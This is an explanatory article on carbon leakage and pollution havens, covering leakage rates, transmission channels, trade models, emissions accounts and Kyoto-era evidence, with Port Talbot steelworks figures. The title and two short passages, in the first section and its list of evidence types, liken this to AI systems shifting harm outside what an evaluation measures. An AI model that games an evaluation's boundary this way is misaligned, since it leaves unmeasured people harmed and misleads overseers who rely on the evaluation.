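# Carbon leakage and pollution havens as evidence that optimization moves harm outside what is measured

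## Environmental targets, their boundaries and how leakage is measured

Carbon leakage occurs when a climate policy causes greenhouse gas emissions to rise outside its boundary, the line between what its target covers and what it leaves out. For a national target, the boundary usually follows the country's borders, but it can also separate one company from another, this year from later years, or one kind of harm from the rest. When pollution moves outside the boundary, the reported figure improves, but the atmosphere may benefit little or not at all. A related argument, that polluting industry moves to "pollution havens" with weak environmental rules, dates from the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put tightly regulated American and Canadian firms in direct competition with firms in Mexico.

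The steelworks at Port Talbot in Wales shows how an emissions target can cover only part of the harm. Its owner stopped making iron in the blast furnaces there on 30 September 2024. The company is supplying customers with imported slab and coil until an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap, opens in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Tata Steel UK's *Looking to a green future as Port Talbot safely closes 'heavy-end'* (2024). British industrial emissions fell by 12%, or 5 million tonnes, in 2025, and the government's *2025 UK greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) attributes most of the fall to blast furnace closures and lower gas use. Those statistics are territorial, so they exclude what other countries emit in making goods for the UK. Britain's 2030 target under the Paris Agreement, a cut of at least 68% from 1990 levels, is also territorial and excludes international aviation and shipping,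 according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

The company's own accounts cover a wider range of emissions. Businesses commonly sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what their own plants and vehicles emit, scope 2 is what power stations and others emit to supply their energy, and scope 3 is what their suppliers and customers emit. Tata Steel UK's *Sustainability Report 2023-2025* gives all three for the last full year of blast furnace operation and for the year the furnaces shut, but its scope 3 figures cover only suppliers.

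| Million tonnes, unless stated | April 2023 to March 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 (own plants) | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Scope 2 (bought energy) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scope 3 (suppliers) | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Total emissions | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Steel coil processed | 2.89 | 2.57 |
| Tonnes emitted per tonne of coil | 2.70 | 2.72 |

Emissions from the company's own plants fell by 3.5 million tonnes, while its suppliers' emissions rose by 2.6 million. Total emissions and the amount of steel both fell by about a tenth, so emissions per tonne of coil were almost exactly the same as before.

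An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and informs decisions about its training, release or use. It also has a boundary, which may leave out people who later rely on the system's output or who are affected by the system without using it. Researchers have measured for decades whether environmental policies that apply pressure inside a boundary push harm outside it.

Port Talbot alone does not prove leakage. The IET's *Climate advisers criticise Port Talbot steel closure over local economic impact* recounts that much of the plant was nearing the end of its working life and that the owner was struggling against cheaper steel from China and Europe. If the furnaces would have shut anyway, climate policy moved none of those 2.6 million tonnes. But policy did play a part, since a £500 million government grant supports the replacement furnace. The imports are also meant to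 be temporary. The amount of the shift that counts as leakage depends on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody observed.

### The leakage rate

The usual measure is a ratio. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, divides the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action by the reduction inside them:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the boundary ÷ cut in emissions inside it

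net cut = cut inside × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 30 tonnes as a result. The leakage rate is 30%, and the world's emissions fall by 70 tonnes. At a rate of 0%, they fall by the full 100 tonnes. Above 100%, the policy increases the world's emissions. If emissions elsewhere rise by 120 tonnes, the world emits 20 tonnes more than it would have without the policy. The rate can also be negative. If the policy leads other countries to emit 10 tonnes less, the rate is −10% and the world's emissions fall by 110 tonnes. Published estimates run from slightly below zero to 90%, and there are some arguments for rates above 100%.

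The numerator and denominator of the fraction are both changes from a baseline, the path emissions would have followed without the policy. If Chinese steel output grows because Chinese cities are growing, the increase is not leakage from a European policy, however large it is. The 2014 IPCC definition reproduced in *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, makes the baseline explicit. Under that definition, the boundary can enclose anything from a single project to a world region.

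A leakage rate well below 100% can still prevent a policy from being adopted. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, observes that a 100-tonne cut with 95 tonnes of leakage is unlikely to attract policymakers, even though it leaves a small gain. With 20 or 30 tonnes of leakage, the environmental benefit is still considerable, but a debate that focuses on the leaked tonnes may make the policy politically impossible.

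Suppose half of the 100-tonne cut comes from cleaner methods and half from making less. If foreign plants replace half of the missing output and emit 1.2 times as much per unit as domestic plants, emissions abroad rise by 50 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 30 tonnes, a leakage rate of 30%. If they instead emitted half as much per unit as domestic plants, the rise would be only 12.5 tonnes. The movement of production and the movement of carbon are therefore different quantities, and Resources for the Future warns against treating them as one. A factory can relocate with little carbon leakage, and total emissions can even fall if the new plant is cleaner. Confusing the two can be self-serving, because an industry that wants protection from foreign competitors gains an environmental argument if it can call any lost order leakage.

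Leakage also differs from the rebound effect, in which a measure such as better insulation saves less energy than engineers expected because people respond by heating their homes more. In the IPCC's *Glossary*, rebound takes place within the same jurisdiction, so a national emissions count includes it, whereas leakage is by definition outside that count.

### How emissions cross the boundary

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), distinguishes five channels of leakage. The competitiveness channel dominates political debate. A carbon price makes steel or cement more expensive to produce, and the firms that pay it lose sales to firms that do not. At first, existing plants abroad produce more. Over a longer period, companies may build their next plant elsewhere, which economists call investment leakage. This is hard to see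 as it happens because the old plant keeps running and the only sign is a lack of new investment.

Leakage through the energy channel can occur without any firm relocating. When a large economy burns less coal, oil or gas, the world price drops and buyers elsewhere burn more. The size of the effect depends on how much fuel producers cut extraction in response, which in practice falls between two extremes. If they extracted the same quantity at any price, all the fuel that one country saved would be burned elsewhere, and leakage through this channel would be 100%. If they cut extraction by the full amount of the lost demand, the price would hold and there would be no leakage through this channel.

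The spread of technology counteracts leakage. A carbon price gives firms a reason to develop cleaner methods. Companies in unregulated countries can then adopt them, which lowers emissions there.

Income effects follow from the other channels. A policy changes what people in different countries earn and therefore what they buy. Economists disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite two theoretical papers in which income effects reduce those emissions and a modelling study of China in which they increase them.

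The remaining channel is internal leakage, which occurs within a single economy when a policy covers only part of it. If a trading scheme exempts firms below a certain size, business can shift to those firms, which may pollute more. If it covers only power stations, electricity becomes more expensive and some households and factories go back to burning fuel themselves. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a cap that applies to firms but not to households and finds that household fossil fuel use is persistently higher than under a cap on both. Overlapping rules can have a similar effect. If a carmaker must meet a national average, a stricter limit in one region lets it sell cleaner cars there and dirtier ones everywhere else without changing that average. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026) cites earlier research that found severe leakage under such rules.

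Leakage through any of these channels can also be classified by who moves the harm. *Carbon Farming* (2026) sets out two terms that specialists use for land-use projects, which pay farmers to store carbon in soil and trees. In activity shifting, the people whom the project covers take the harmful activity somewhere else. For example, a project protects a forest, and the farmers it displaces clear another one outside the project area. In market leakage, the protected land produces less food or timber, so prices rise and people with no part in the project clear land elsewhere to meet the demand.

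Both kinds of leakage occur in industry. A company can run down its plant in a regulated region and send the orders to a sister plant, or it can shrink and lose the orders to a rival. The effect on the climate is the same, but the remedies differ. Requiring a company to report on all its subsidiaries will reveal the sister plant's output, but not the rival's extra output or the extra oil that a driver on another continent burns because the price fell. The Port Talbot imports appear in Tata's scope 3 figures partly because the company was bringing in steel from its own European and Indian operations and accounting for it.

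Expansion by others also does not require evasion or bad faith. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) models payments to producers of renewable energy for the emissions they avoid. Under certain conditions, such payments can raise total emissions once prices have adjusted across the whole economy, even though every recipient has met the terms of the contract. GRID-Arendal's *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, an online edition of an IPCC report, cautions that leakage, despite the mild term, may be large and predictable.

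### Pollution havens

Research on pollution havens focuses on the competitiveness channel but covers all kinds of pollutants. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) distinguishes two claims from this research that are easily confused. The pollution haven effect is that tighter environmental rules cause a country to export fewer dirty goods or import more of them. The pollution haven hypothesis is that lower trade barriers, with environmental rules unchanged, cause polluting industry to move from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones.

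The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim. Taylor derives it from a model he built with Brian Copeland in 1994, in which a rich North and a poor South differ only in the skills of their workers. Because the North is richer, it chooses tighter regulation, which makes dirty goods expensive there, and when trade opens the South specialises in them. Pollution falls in the North but rises in the South and in the world as a whole. The result is this clear because the model leaves out every other reason for countries to trade. Real countries differ in capital, infrastructure and access to raw materials as well as skills. If heavy industry needs cheap capital and reliable power, and rich countries have more of both, freer trade could draw dirty production towards the strict countries even while their regulations push some of it away.

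The effect is thus necessary for the hypothesis but not sufficient. A study that finds no effect counts against both, while one that does find it shows that regulation influences where firms produce, but not whether regulation matters more than everything else. The hypothesis also does not imply that trade raises or lowers welfare, though in the 1994 model trade leaves people better off. Taylor distinguishes the hypothesis from environmental dumping, where competition between governments leads them to set weaker rules than they otherwise would.

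Carbon leakage overlaps with the haven effect, but it can also happen through cheaper fuel, without any trade in dirty goods. A tonne of carbon dioxide also causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, whereas soot or solvent fumes that move abroad harm different people and leave the original neighbours with cleaner air.

### Emissions trading and free permits

Much of the modern evidence comes from emissions trading systems. A government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and issues permits up to that amount, and each firm must hand in a permit for every tonne it emits. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that cannot, and this trading sets a carbon price. Chen and colleagues count 38 such systems in 2025, covering about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

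To discourage firms from leaving, governments often give them some permits for free, a practice called free allocation. Firms still have a reason to cut emissions, because they can sell the permits they don't use. Free permits encourage a firm to keep producing at home if it earns them for each tonne of output, but not if it can close a plant, sell the permits and manufacture abroad. Most of the studies of traded goods in Chen and colleagues' review cover the first three phases of the European system, when vulnerable industries received generous free permits. A finding of no leakage in those years therefore doesn't show that a carbon price without free permits would cause none.

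### What each kind of evidence can establish

Studies that measure a policy's effects after it has begun (ex-post studies) have to estimate the baseline because they can't observe it. The standard technique is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in a similar unregulated group. If emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 80 at regulated plants and from 100 to 90 at unregulated ones, the estimated effect of the policy is a cut of 10 tonnes. This assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

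Leakage can bias this comparison. Suppose the unregulated plants pick up some of the business the regulated plants lose, and end at 95 tonnes instead of 90. The estimated cut rises to 15 tonnes, so the displaced pollution makes the policy look more effective than it was. To detect leakage, researchers therefore have to compare the unregulated plants with others too remote from the regulated firms to have gained business from them.

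The main kinds of evidence differ in how much of the world they take in and how well they isolate a cause:

- Economic models forecast a policy's effects before it begins (ex-ante studies). They can include every channel at once and hold everything but the policy fixed, but their results depend on assumptions. Many assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out investment leakage from the start.
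- Trade and emissions accounts trace embodied emissions, those released in making a good wherever that happened. They show how far a country's consumption relies on pollution abroad, but cannot by themselves show that a climate policy put it there.
- Comparisons of regulated and unregulated plants or firms come closest to identifying cause, usually for one channel at a time. They cannot add up leakage across the world economy, and some count new foreign subsidiaries instead of emissions.
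- Records of ownership, suppliers and waste shipments can follow harm from a particular company to wherever it went, which helps to separate shifting by the company from expansion by its rivals.
- Satellites and independent monitors measure pollution at places and times that the official instruments miss. They can reveal a gap between the measured and the unmonitored, though not always who intended it.
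- Experiments on AI systems let the researcher draw the boundary and observe both sides of it. They can establish that a partial measure caused a behaviour in the experiment, but not how often the same thing happens in ordinary use.

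## What economic models predict

*North-South Trade and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1994) sets out the model behind the pollution haven hypothesis. In the model, a rich North and a poor South can each make a wide range of goods, some of which pollute much more than others. All production causes some pollution, which harms only the region where the production takes place. Firms can reduce their pollution, but this uses resources that could have produced more goods.

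Each government taxes pollution, weighing the income that comes with it against the harm to residents, and the richer North sets the higher tax. Before the two regions trade, they pollute equally. The North's larger economy adds pollution (the scale effect), but its higher tax offsets this by making firms produce each good more cleanly (the technique effect).

Trade leads the South to specialise in dirty goods, and economists call this change in what each region makes the composition effect. World pollution rises because the dirtiest industries end up where firms do least to clean up. This happens even though each government sets the best tax for its own residents and no firm breaks the rules.

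### The chain from income to pollution

Taylor later split this argument into a chain so that economists could examine each link separately:

country characteristics → environmental regulation → production costs → trade and investment → pollution, prices and incomes

Changes in income and prices then feed back into regulation, and the adjustments continue until the system settles. The hypothesis can fail at any of these steps.

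Regulation may not follow from income as the model assumes. In a study that Taylor reviews, Fredriksson and Mani compared 118 countries and found that income per head had no direct effect on the strictness of environmental rules after accounting for political stability and honest government. Taylor does not think this refutes the model, because income was the best predictor of stability and honesty. Migration can also affect regulation. In a model by Elbers and Withagen, skilled workers leave polluted countries, which can deter governments from weakening their rules.

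Taylor considers the link from regulation to costs one of the least contentious. But countries with very different rules can still have similar costs if cleaner methods developed in one country spread to others. The rules must also raise costs more in dirty industries than in clean ones. If they raised all costs by the same proportion, relative prices would not change and no country would gain an advantage in dirty goods.

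The effect of pollution control costs on trade is hard to test because governments choose tariffs and environmental rules together. In a model by Regibeau and Gallegos, a government that is free to set tariffs can reward a firm for installing clean technology by protecting it from imports. That country ends up with high pollution control costs and few imports, while a country committed to free trade has dirty production, no control costs and many imports. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that strict environmental rules keep imports out.

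Specialising in dirty goods need not make a country more polluted. Di Maria and Smulders modelled a world in which trade also changes what northern firms invent, and some of their inventions spread south. Pollution in the South may then stay level or fall despite this specialisation. Trade may also encourage governments to cooperate. Sigman studied international rivers and found that one standard measure of water pollution was lower where the countries along a river traded more with each other.

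### When dirty industry needs capital

The 1994 model leaves out capital, which heavy industry needs and rich countries have in abundance. *A Simple Model of Trade, Capital Mobility, and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1997) adds capital to the theory, with a clean good made with labour and a dirty good made with capital.

Pollution in each region depends on the share of the clean good in its output:

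pollution = [β − (β − α) × clean share] ÷ γ

Here α and β are the shares of production costs that firms in the clean and dirty industries pay for the right to pollute, and γ measures how much people dislike pollution. Because β is larger than α, a region pollutes less when it shifts towards the clean good.

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.01. Consumers everywhere spend half their money on each good, and the North earns three quarters of the world's income once trade opens. The outcome then depends on how much more capital per worker the North has.

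| | Clean share, North | Clean share, South | Pollution, North | Pollution, South | Pollution, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% | 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Trade, North has 17% more capital per worker | 55% | 35% | 28 | 36 | 64 |
| Trade, North has six times the capital per worker | 45% | 65% | 32 | 24 | 56 |

If the North has a small lead in capital, it exports clean goods and world pollution rises, as in the 1994 model. If the lead is large, the North exports dirty goods despite its stricter rules, and world pollution falls. In both cases the northern tax is three times the southern one because it rises in proportion to income. A dollar's worth of dirty goods causes a third as much pollution in the North as in the South, so world pollution depends on where those goods are made.

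Copeland and Taylor show that, however large the North's lead in capital per worker, a sufficiently rich North will have pollution rules strict enough to outweigh the advantage that lead gives it in dirty goods. Allowing capital to move between countries reverses the effect of trade on world pollution. World pollution rises if the North had been exporting dirty goods, as dirty production shifts south, and falls if the North had been exporting clean goods.

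These models deal with local pollution, but greenhouse gases from any country harm every country, which gives governments a reason to free-ride. When one country cuts its emissions, an extra tonne from elsewhere does less damage, so other countries have less reason to make cuts of their own. Trade can reverse this effect. Copeland and Taylor's *Free Trade and Global Warming* shows that a cut by the rich North can make it in the poor South's own interest to cut its emissions, even without a treaty requiring it, which would make leakage negative. Theory alone therefore cannot determine the size or direction of leakage, and forecasts have to rely on numbers for particular countries and industries.

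### How a simulation produces a leakage rate

Many forecasts come from computable general-equilibrium models, which represent all the markets in an economy at once. Such a model starts from a record of who made, bought and sold what in a particular year. In *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford use 2017 data from the Global Trade Analysis Project, a research consortium whose database covers 141 countries and 19 groups of smaller ones, along with their carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. They condense the data to 12 regions and 13 sectors.

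The modellers then add rules of behaviour. Firms choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and households buy whatever satisfies them most within their budgets. Numbers called elasticities set how strongly firms and households respond to price changes. The modellers adjust the remaining numbers until the model reproduces the data for the starting year.

Next the modellers introduce a policy. Böhringer and colleagues impose a price of $75 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the European Union and the other G7 countries, and none elsewhere. The computer searches for a new set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market. The modellers then compare emissions in the new solution with those in the starting year to find the cut inside the group and the rise outside it, which together give the leakage rate. They know the baseline exactly because it is the starting year.

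The amount of leakage a model predicts depends heavily on how easily buyers can swap domestic goods for foreign ones. Most models follow the economist Paul Armington's 1969 assumption that versions of a product from different countries, such as German and Indian steel, are close but imperfect substitutes. This explains why countries often import and export the same product, and it keeps a small change in costs from moving a whole industry abroad in the model. The Armington elasticity measures how far buyers shift between domestic and foreign versions when their relative price changes.

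Suppose a country uses 80 tonnes of its own steel and 20 tonnes of imported steel, and a carbon price makes its own steel 10% more expensive relative to imports. If total use stays at 100 tonnes, imports rise to about 23 tonnes with an elasticity of 2 and to about 35 tonnes with an elasticity of 8. The higher elasticity implies that more than four times as much production moves abroad. In a simplified calculation with the database's standard elasticities, Böhringer and colleagues find that the $75 carbon price raises G7 demand for energy-intensive goods from other regions by 3–4%.

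Assumptions about fuel supply matter at least as much. Many general-equilibrium studies find that cheaper fuel abroad causes more leakage than lost competitiveness does, but they generally assume that oil producers compete and keep pumping when the price falls. If OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, instead restricts supply to protect its profits, leakage through the oil market may drop sharply and even turn negative.

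Simulations also group products together. *Models for the analysis of international interrelations of the EU ETS* (Lutz, Banning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the German Environment Agency, notes that the whole chemical industry is often a single sector in international data, although European policy targets narrower products such as fertiliser. Modellers also often use a single elasticity to represent all the ways a complex production process could change. The report advises users to separate a model's findings about the economy from artefacts of its assumptions.

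### What 25 forecasting studies found

Chen and colleagues pooled 217 estimates of leakage from 25 studies that forecast the effects of emissions trading. The estimates range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. The reviewers call the mean illustrative and warn against applying it to any other scheme. The studies cover different countries, industries and policies, and the reviewers did not grade their quality because no standard tool exists for grading models.

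To explain the spread, the reviewers used a meta-regression, a statistical method that relates each estimate to the features of the study behind it. For each further 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered, the estimated leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower. Wider coverage leaves fewer places for production to move to. Which countries join also matters. Among the reviewed studies, Paroussos and colleagues find that leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort, and Boeters and Bollen find that including fuel exporters is crucial to limiting leakage through energy prices.

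Estimated leakage rates were about 9 points lower when the simulated policy included a measure against leakage. Border adjustments, which are charges on imports that match the carbon price domestic producers pay, lowered the rate by about 8 points. Subsidies tied to a firm's output lowered it by 6.5, though that figure rests on few estimates and is not statistically significant. Neither measure stops other countries from burning more fuel when its price falls, which helps explain why leakage remains.

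In Chen and colleagues' sample, general-equilibrium models gave leakage rates about 17 points lower than other models, possibly because price changes spreading through the whole economy dampen a policy's initial effect. But earlier reviews by Branger and Quirion and by Xie and Rousseau found higher leakage in general-equilibrium models. The choice of studies may account for the disagreement. Many of the other models in Chen and colleagues' sample cover only energy or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage tends to be high. The earlier reviews had relatively few estimates from other models, and those were unusually low. The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence that either method is biased.

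The Armington elasticity, which drives trade within individual models, did not have a statistically significant effect on estimated leakage in the pooled data. Too few of the pooled estimates came with a usable elasticity value for the comparison to detect a difference. Individual studies that vary the elasticity do find more leakage at higher values.

The review also found much lower leakage rates through energy prices than through competitiveness, which seems to contradict the general-equilibrium studies that Böhringer and colleagues cite. But only two studies in the sample isolated the energy channel, and both simulated regional schemes within a single country. They left out international fuel markets, where the effect should be strongest.

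Higher carbon prices were associated with slightly less leakage, although one might expect more. The relationship is hard to interpret because many models take the emissions target as given and calculate the price needed to meet it. In these models, anything that changes leakage, such as a border charge or a larger group of countries, can also change the price. Among models that take the price as given, the relationship was not statistically significant.

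Some forecasts for electricity are well above the mean. Caron and colleagues estimated a leakage rate of 45% for California's trading scheme, which power stations in neighbouring states can undercut. Daubanes and colleagues estimated 42% for American power generation, but argued that the rate could exceed 100% if it included the increases in American coal exports and world gas production caused by the switch from coal to gas. A more recent simulation, *The Global Trade and Environmental Effects of Carbon Border Tariffs* (2026), divides the world into 10 regions and 29 sectors and also finds significant leakage from Europe's carbon price when there is no charge on imports.

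### What simulations cannot observe

Simulated firms respond to costs because the modeller's equations make them. The results therefore estimate how much pollution would move if real firms behaved the same way, but they are not evidence that any firm has. Agreement between simulations is also weaker evidence than it appears, since many of them use the same database and the same theory of trade. The finding that wider coverage reduces leakage comes from comparing models with one another, not from observing what happened as more countries joined a real group.

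The elasticities come from past trade data. They measure how buyers responded to earlier price changes, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a carbon price that is larger or that firms expect to last. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Justin Caron's argument that these elasticities tightly constrain the leakage rates that general-equilibrium models can produce.

A simulated leakage rate also covers only the channels that the modeller includes. Most models ignore transport costs, which can keep heavy goods such as cement close to their buyers, so they may overstate leakage in some industries. Few models can represent a company that hands its dirtiest work to a supplier. Many also leave out investment leakage, which may be a serious omission because studies of existing carbon prices have found more leakage through investment than through trade in goods.

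## What trade and emissions accounts show

Emissions accounts record what countries have already released, so they can show whether the location of dirty production really has changed. A production-based account assigns emissions to the country where they occur, as most national climate targets do. A consumption-based account assigns them to the country where people use the resulting goods. Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* gives the conversion between the two:

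consumption-based emissions = production-based emissions − emissions embodied in exports + emissions embodied in imports

Suppose the world consists of a North and a South that each emit 100 tonnes. Ten of the North's tonnes come from making goods for the South, and 30 of the South's come from making goods for the North.

| Tonnes | North | South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based emissions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
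| Minus embodied in exports | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Plus embodied in imports | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Consumption-based emissions | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Now suppose the North closes steelworks that emitted 20 tonnes and buys the same steel from the South, where making it releases 25 tonnes. The North's production-based emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 80, but its consumption-based emissions, also known as its carbon footprint, rise from 120 tonnes to 125.

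A car's embodied emissions include those from the steel in its body and from the coal that powered the steelworks. Statisticians trace these emissions with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The OECD's *Greenhouse gas footprint indicators* combine multi-country tables with data on each industry's emissions. The source data rarely show which foreign supplier served which industry, so researchers make assumptions. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, for example, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) assume that if the United States gets 20% of its steel from China, every American industry that uses steel gets 20% of it from there.

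### Imported emissions since 1990

The best-known historical estimates come from a database of 113 countries and 57 economic sectors that Peters, Minx and colleagues built for *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008* (2011). Between 1990 and 2008, carbon dioxide emissions levelled off in developed countries and doubled in developing ones. Emissions from making traded goods and services rose from 4.3 billion tonnes (20% of the world total) to 7.8 billion (26%).

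Making the goods that developing countries exported to developed countries emitted more carbon than making the goods they imported from them, and this net transfer of emissions grew from 0.4 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion. The transfer exceeded the emission reductions under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Most developed countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from producing what they consume, grew faster than their territorial emissions.

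Trade still accounts for more than 20% of the world's emissions, according to *Beyond the Border*, Oger's 2026 brief from the Institute for European Environmental Policy. The European Union's footprint is 4.0 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, 21% more than it emits at home. About 1.4 billion tonnes of this arise abroad. These figures imply that the EU emits about 3.3 billion tonnes at home, of which roughly 0.7 billion come from making exports.

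Imports made up just over a third of the EU's footprint in 2023, seven percentage points more than in 2015, according to Global Trade Review's *More than 20% of global emissions linked to international trade, data shows*. The share exceeds 40% in Sweden, Austria and Spain. This share can rise without any growth in imported emissions if domestic emissions fall. For example, if a footprint consists of 72 tonnes from home and 28 from abroad, cutting the domestic part to 52 tonnes raises the imported share from 28% to 35%.

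China produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. That production-based figure includes emissions from factories that supply foreign buyers, but China's own consumption is also a large source. Oger's brief ranks the EU's footprint fourth in the world, behind those of China, the United States and India.

### Why imported emissions are not the same as leakage

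In the two-country example, the South already emitted 30 tonnes making goods for the North before the steelworks closed, and those emissions may have had nothing to do with climate policy. As at Port Talbot, even the 25 tonnes from the replacement steel count as leakage only if policy caused the closure.

Net transfers exceeded the Kyoto reductions, but this does not imply a leakage rate above 100%. Trade was growing almost everywhere. Aichele and Felbermayr found that average imports between countries with the same Kyoto status (both committed or neither) rose by about 75% from 1997–2000 to 2004–2007. Peters and colleagues found that manufacturing industries that use relatively little energy played a key role in the transfers. A carbon price adds less to these industries' costs than to those of steel or cement, which suggests that much of the growth in transfers had other causes.

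A footprint can also misrepresent how trade affects world emissions. *The narrowing gap in developed and developing country emission intensities* reports the criticism that consumption-based accounts ignore differences in technology. Suppose a country emits 5 tonnes to make steel for a buyer whose next-best supplier would have emitted 20. The world emits 15 tonnes less, but the exporter's footprint does not reflect the saving. Some researchers therefore adjust the accounts by comparing actual embodied emissions with hypothetical ones.

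### Did the Kyoto Protocol cause leakage?

Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries that ratified binding Kyoto targets with countries that had none, to separate the effect of climate policy from the general growth of trade. Their data cover 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, and most of the committed countries ratified between 2001 and 2003. After ratification, the carbon embodied in imports was about 28% higher than before when only the importing country had a target, 15% higher when both or neither country had one, and about 1% higher when only the exporting country did.

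These raw differences could have other explanations, so the researchers used a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the costs of trading. They controlled for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for each country's circumstances in each year. They estimated that the commitments increased the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones by about 8%, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3%. The 2015 journal version of *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* has the same main figures.

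The size of the effect depends on how the researchers make the comparison:

| Version of the analysis | Extra carbon embodied in imports |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8% |
| Based on year-to-year changes | 2% |
| Without China and former communist countries | 3% |
| With technology fixed at its 2000 level | 5% |
| Averages for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 | 10% |

Aichele and Felbermayr regard the 2% as a lower bound, because errors in measuring climate policy distort year-to-year changes more. The lower figure without China and the former communist countries is harder to dismiss, because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as other countries began to ratify Kyoto, and its exports then surged for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

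The 8% also combines more carbon in a committed country's imports with less carbon in its exports. When the researchers estimated the two separately, with weaker controls for why countries ratified, a commitment raised the carbon in imports by only 2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Exports changed more, falling by about 10% in value and about 8% in carbon intensity. The lost sales may indicate leakage if foreign factories made the goods instead, but a country can lower its carbon intensity by cleaning up its factories, without causing anyone else to emit more. The 5% estimate, which excludes improvements in technology, is therefore a better guide to how much production moved.

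The results for individual industries strengthen the case for leakage. Eight of the 12 industries showed a clear increase of 8% to 24%. The largest effects were in carbon-intensive industries such as basic metals and paper, where a carbon price should matter most. Textiles and leather showed a decrease.

The study's measure of climate policy is crude. It treats all binding targets alike, although Germany had to cut emissions by 21% from 1990 levels and Spain could increase them by 15%. Aichele and Felbermayr also assume that ratification led to stricter policies, even though the targets applied only from 2008, after the data end. They expect this imprecision to make the estimated effect too small. They cannot convert the effect into a leakage rate because they don't know how much Kyoto cut emissions at home.

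In a later presentation, Felbermayr (2018) reported results for whole countries. Countries that ratified Kyoto might have cut emissions anyway, so Felbermayr predicted ratification from whether a country and its neighbours had joined the International Criminal Court, a decision that should have little effect of its own on emissions. Felbermayr found that Kyoto reduced territorial emissions but found no effect on carbon footprints. Taken at face value, this means that imports cancelled out the domestic cuts. But the comparison extends only to 2007, and it could have missed a change in footprints.

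A 2008 World Bank study found no evidence that carbon taxes caused leakage through trade. Aichele and Felbermayr object that it measured the value of trade instead of the carbon embodied in it, and did not account for why some countries adopt climate policies. The null result is still consistent with Aichele and Felbermayr's own finding that Kyoto had little detectable effect on imports considered separately.

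### Scale, composition and technique

Another way to look for offshoring is to ask why a country's own pollution fell. Economists use the scale, composition and technique effects from Copeland and Taylor's model to divide the change into three parts:

change in pollution = scale effect + composition effect + technique effect

Suppose a country makes 50 units of steel, emitting 1.8 tonnes per unit, and 50 units of electronics, emitting 0.2 tonnes per unit. Ten years later, it makes the same amount of steel with lower emissions per unit, and its electronics output has risen to 75 units.

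| Step | Emissions afterwards, tonnes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | |
| Output grows by 25% with the same mix of goods | 125 | Scale: +25 |
| Steel's share of output falls from 50% to 40% | 105 | Composition: −20 |
| Emissions per unit of steel fall to 1.0 tonne | 65 | Technique: −40 |

If steelmaking had moved abroad, the loss would appear in the composition effect, which is 20 tonnes. The departure of whole industries could therefore explain at most 20 tonnes, unless the country would otherwise have shifted towards dirtier goods. It could explain less, because some of the effect may come from people spending more of their growing incomes on electronics.

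Aichele and Felbermayr's data offer some evidence that technique matters more than the mix of exports. When they fixed technology at its 2000 level, the fall in the carbon intensity of committed countries' exports disappeared. If those countries had shifted their exports towards cleaner industries, part of the fall would have remained.

*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell in 35 economies between 2015 and 2024 while their output grew. In those economies, changes in composition (what they produced) and technique (how they produced it) together more than offset the effect of growth. The paper also reports that the carbon released per unit of energy fell by about 1.5% a year in the EU and 1.3% in the United States. Cleaner energy probably explains much of that fall, although closing coal-fired steelworks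 would lower the figure too.

### Offshoring that looks like cleaner technique

A large technique effect does not rule out offshoring. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2016), in *Trade and the Environment*, divide the technique effect further and show that an industry can appear cleaner without any plant changing how it works. Suppose an industry has two plants of equal size, one emitting 2 tonnes per unit of output and the other 1 tonne. If the dirtier plant closes, the industry's average falls from 1.5 tonnes to 1. Foreign plants may now be making the goods that plant made, but a calculation based on industry averages still counts the fall as a technique effect.

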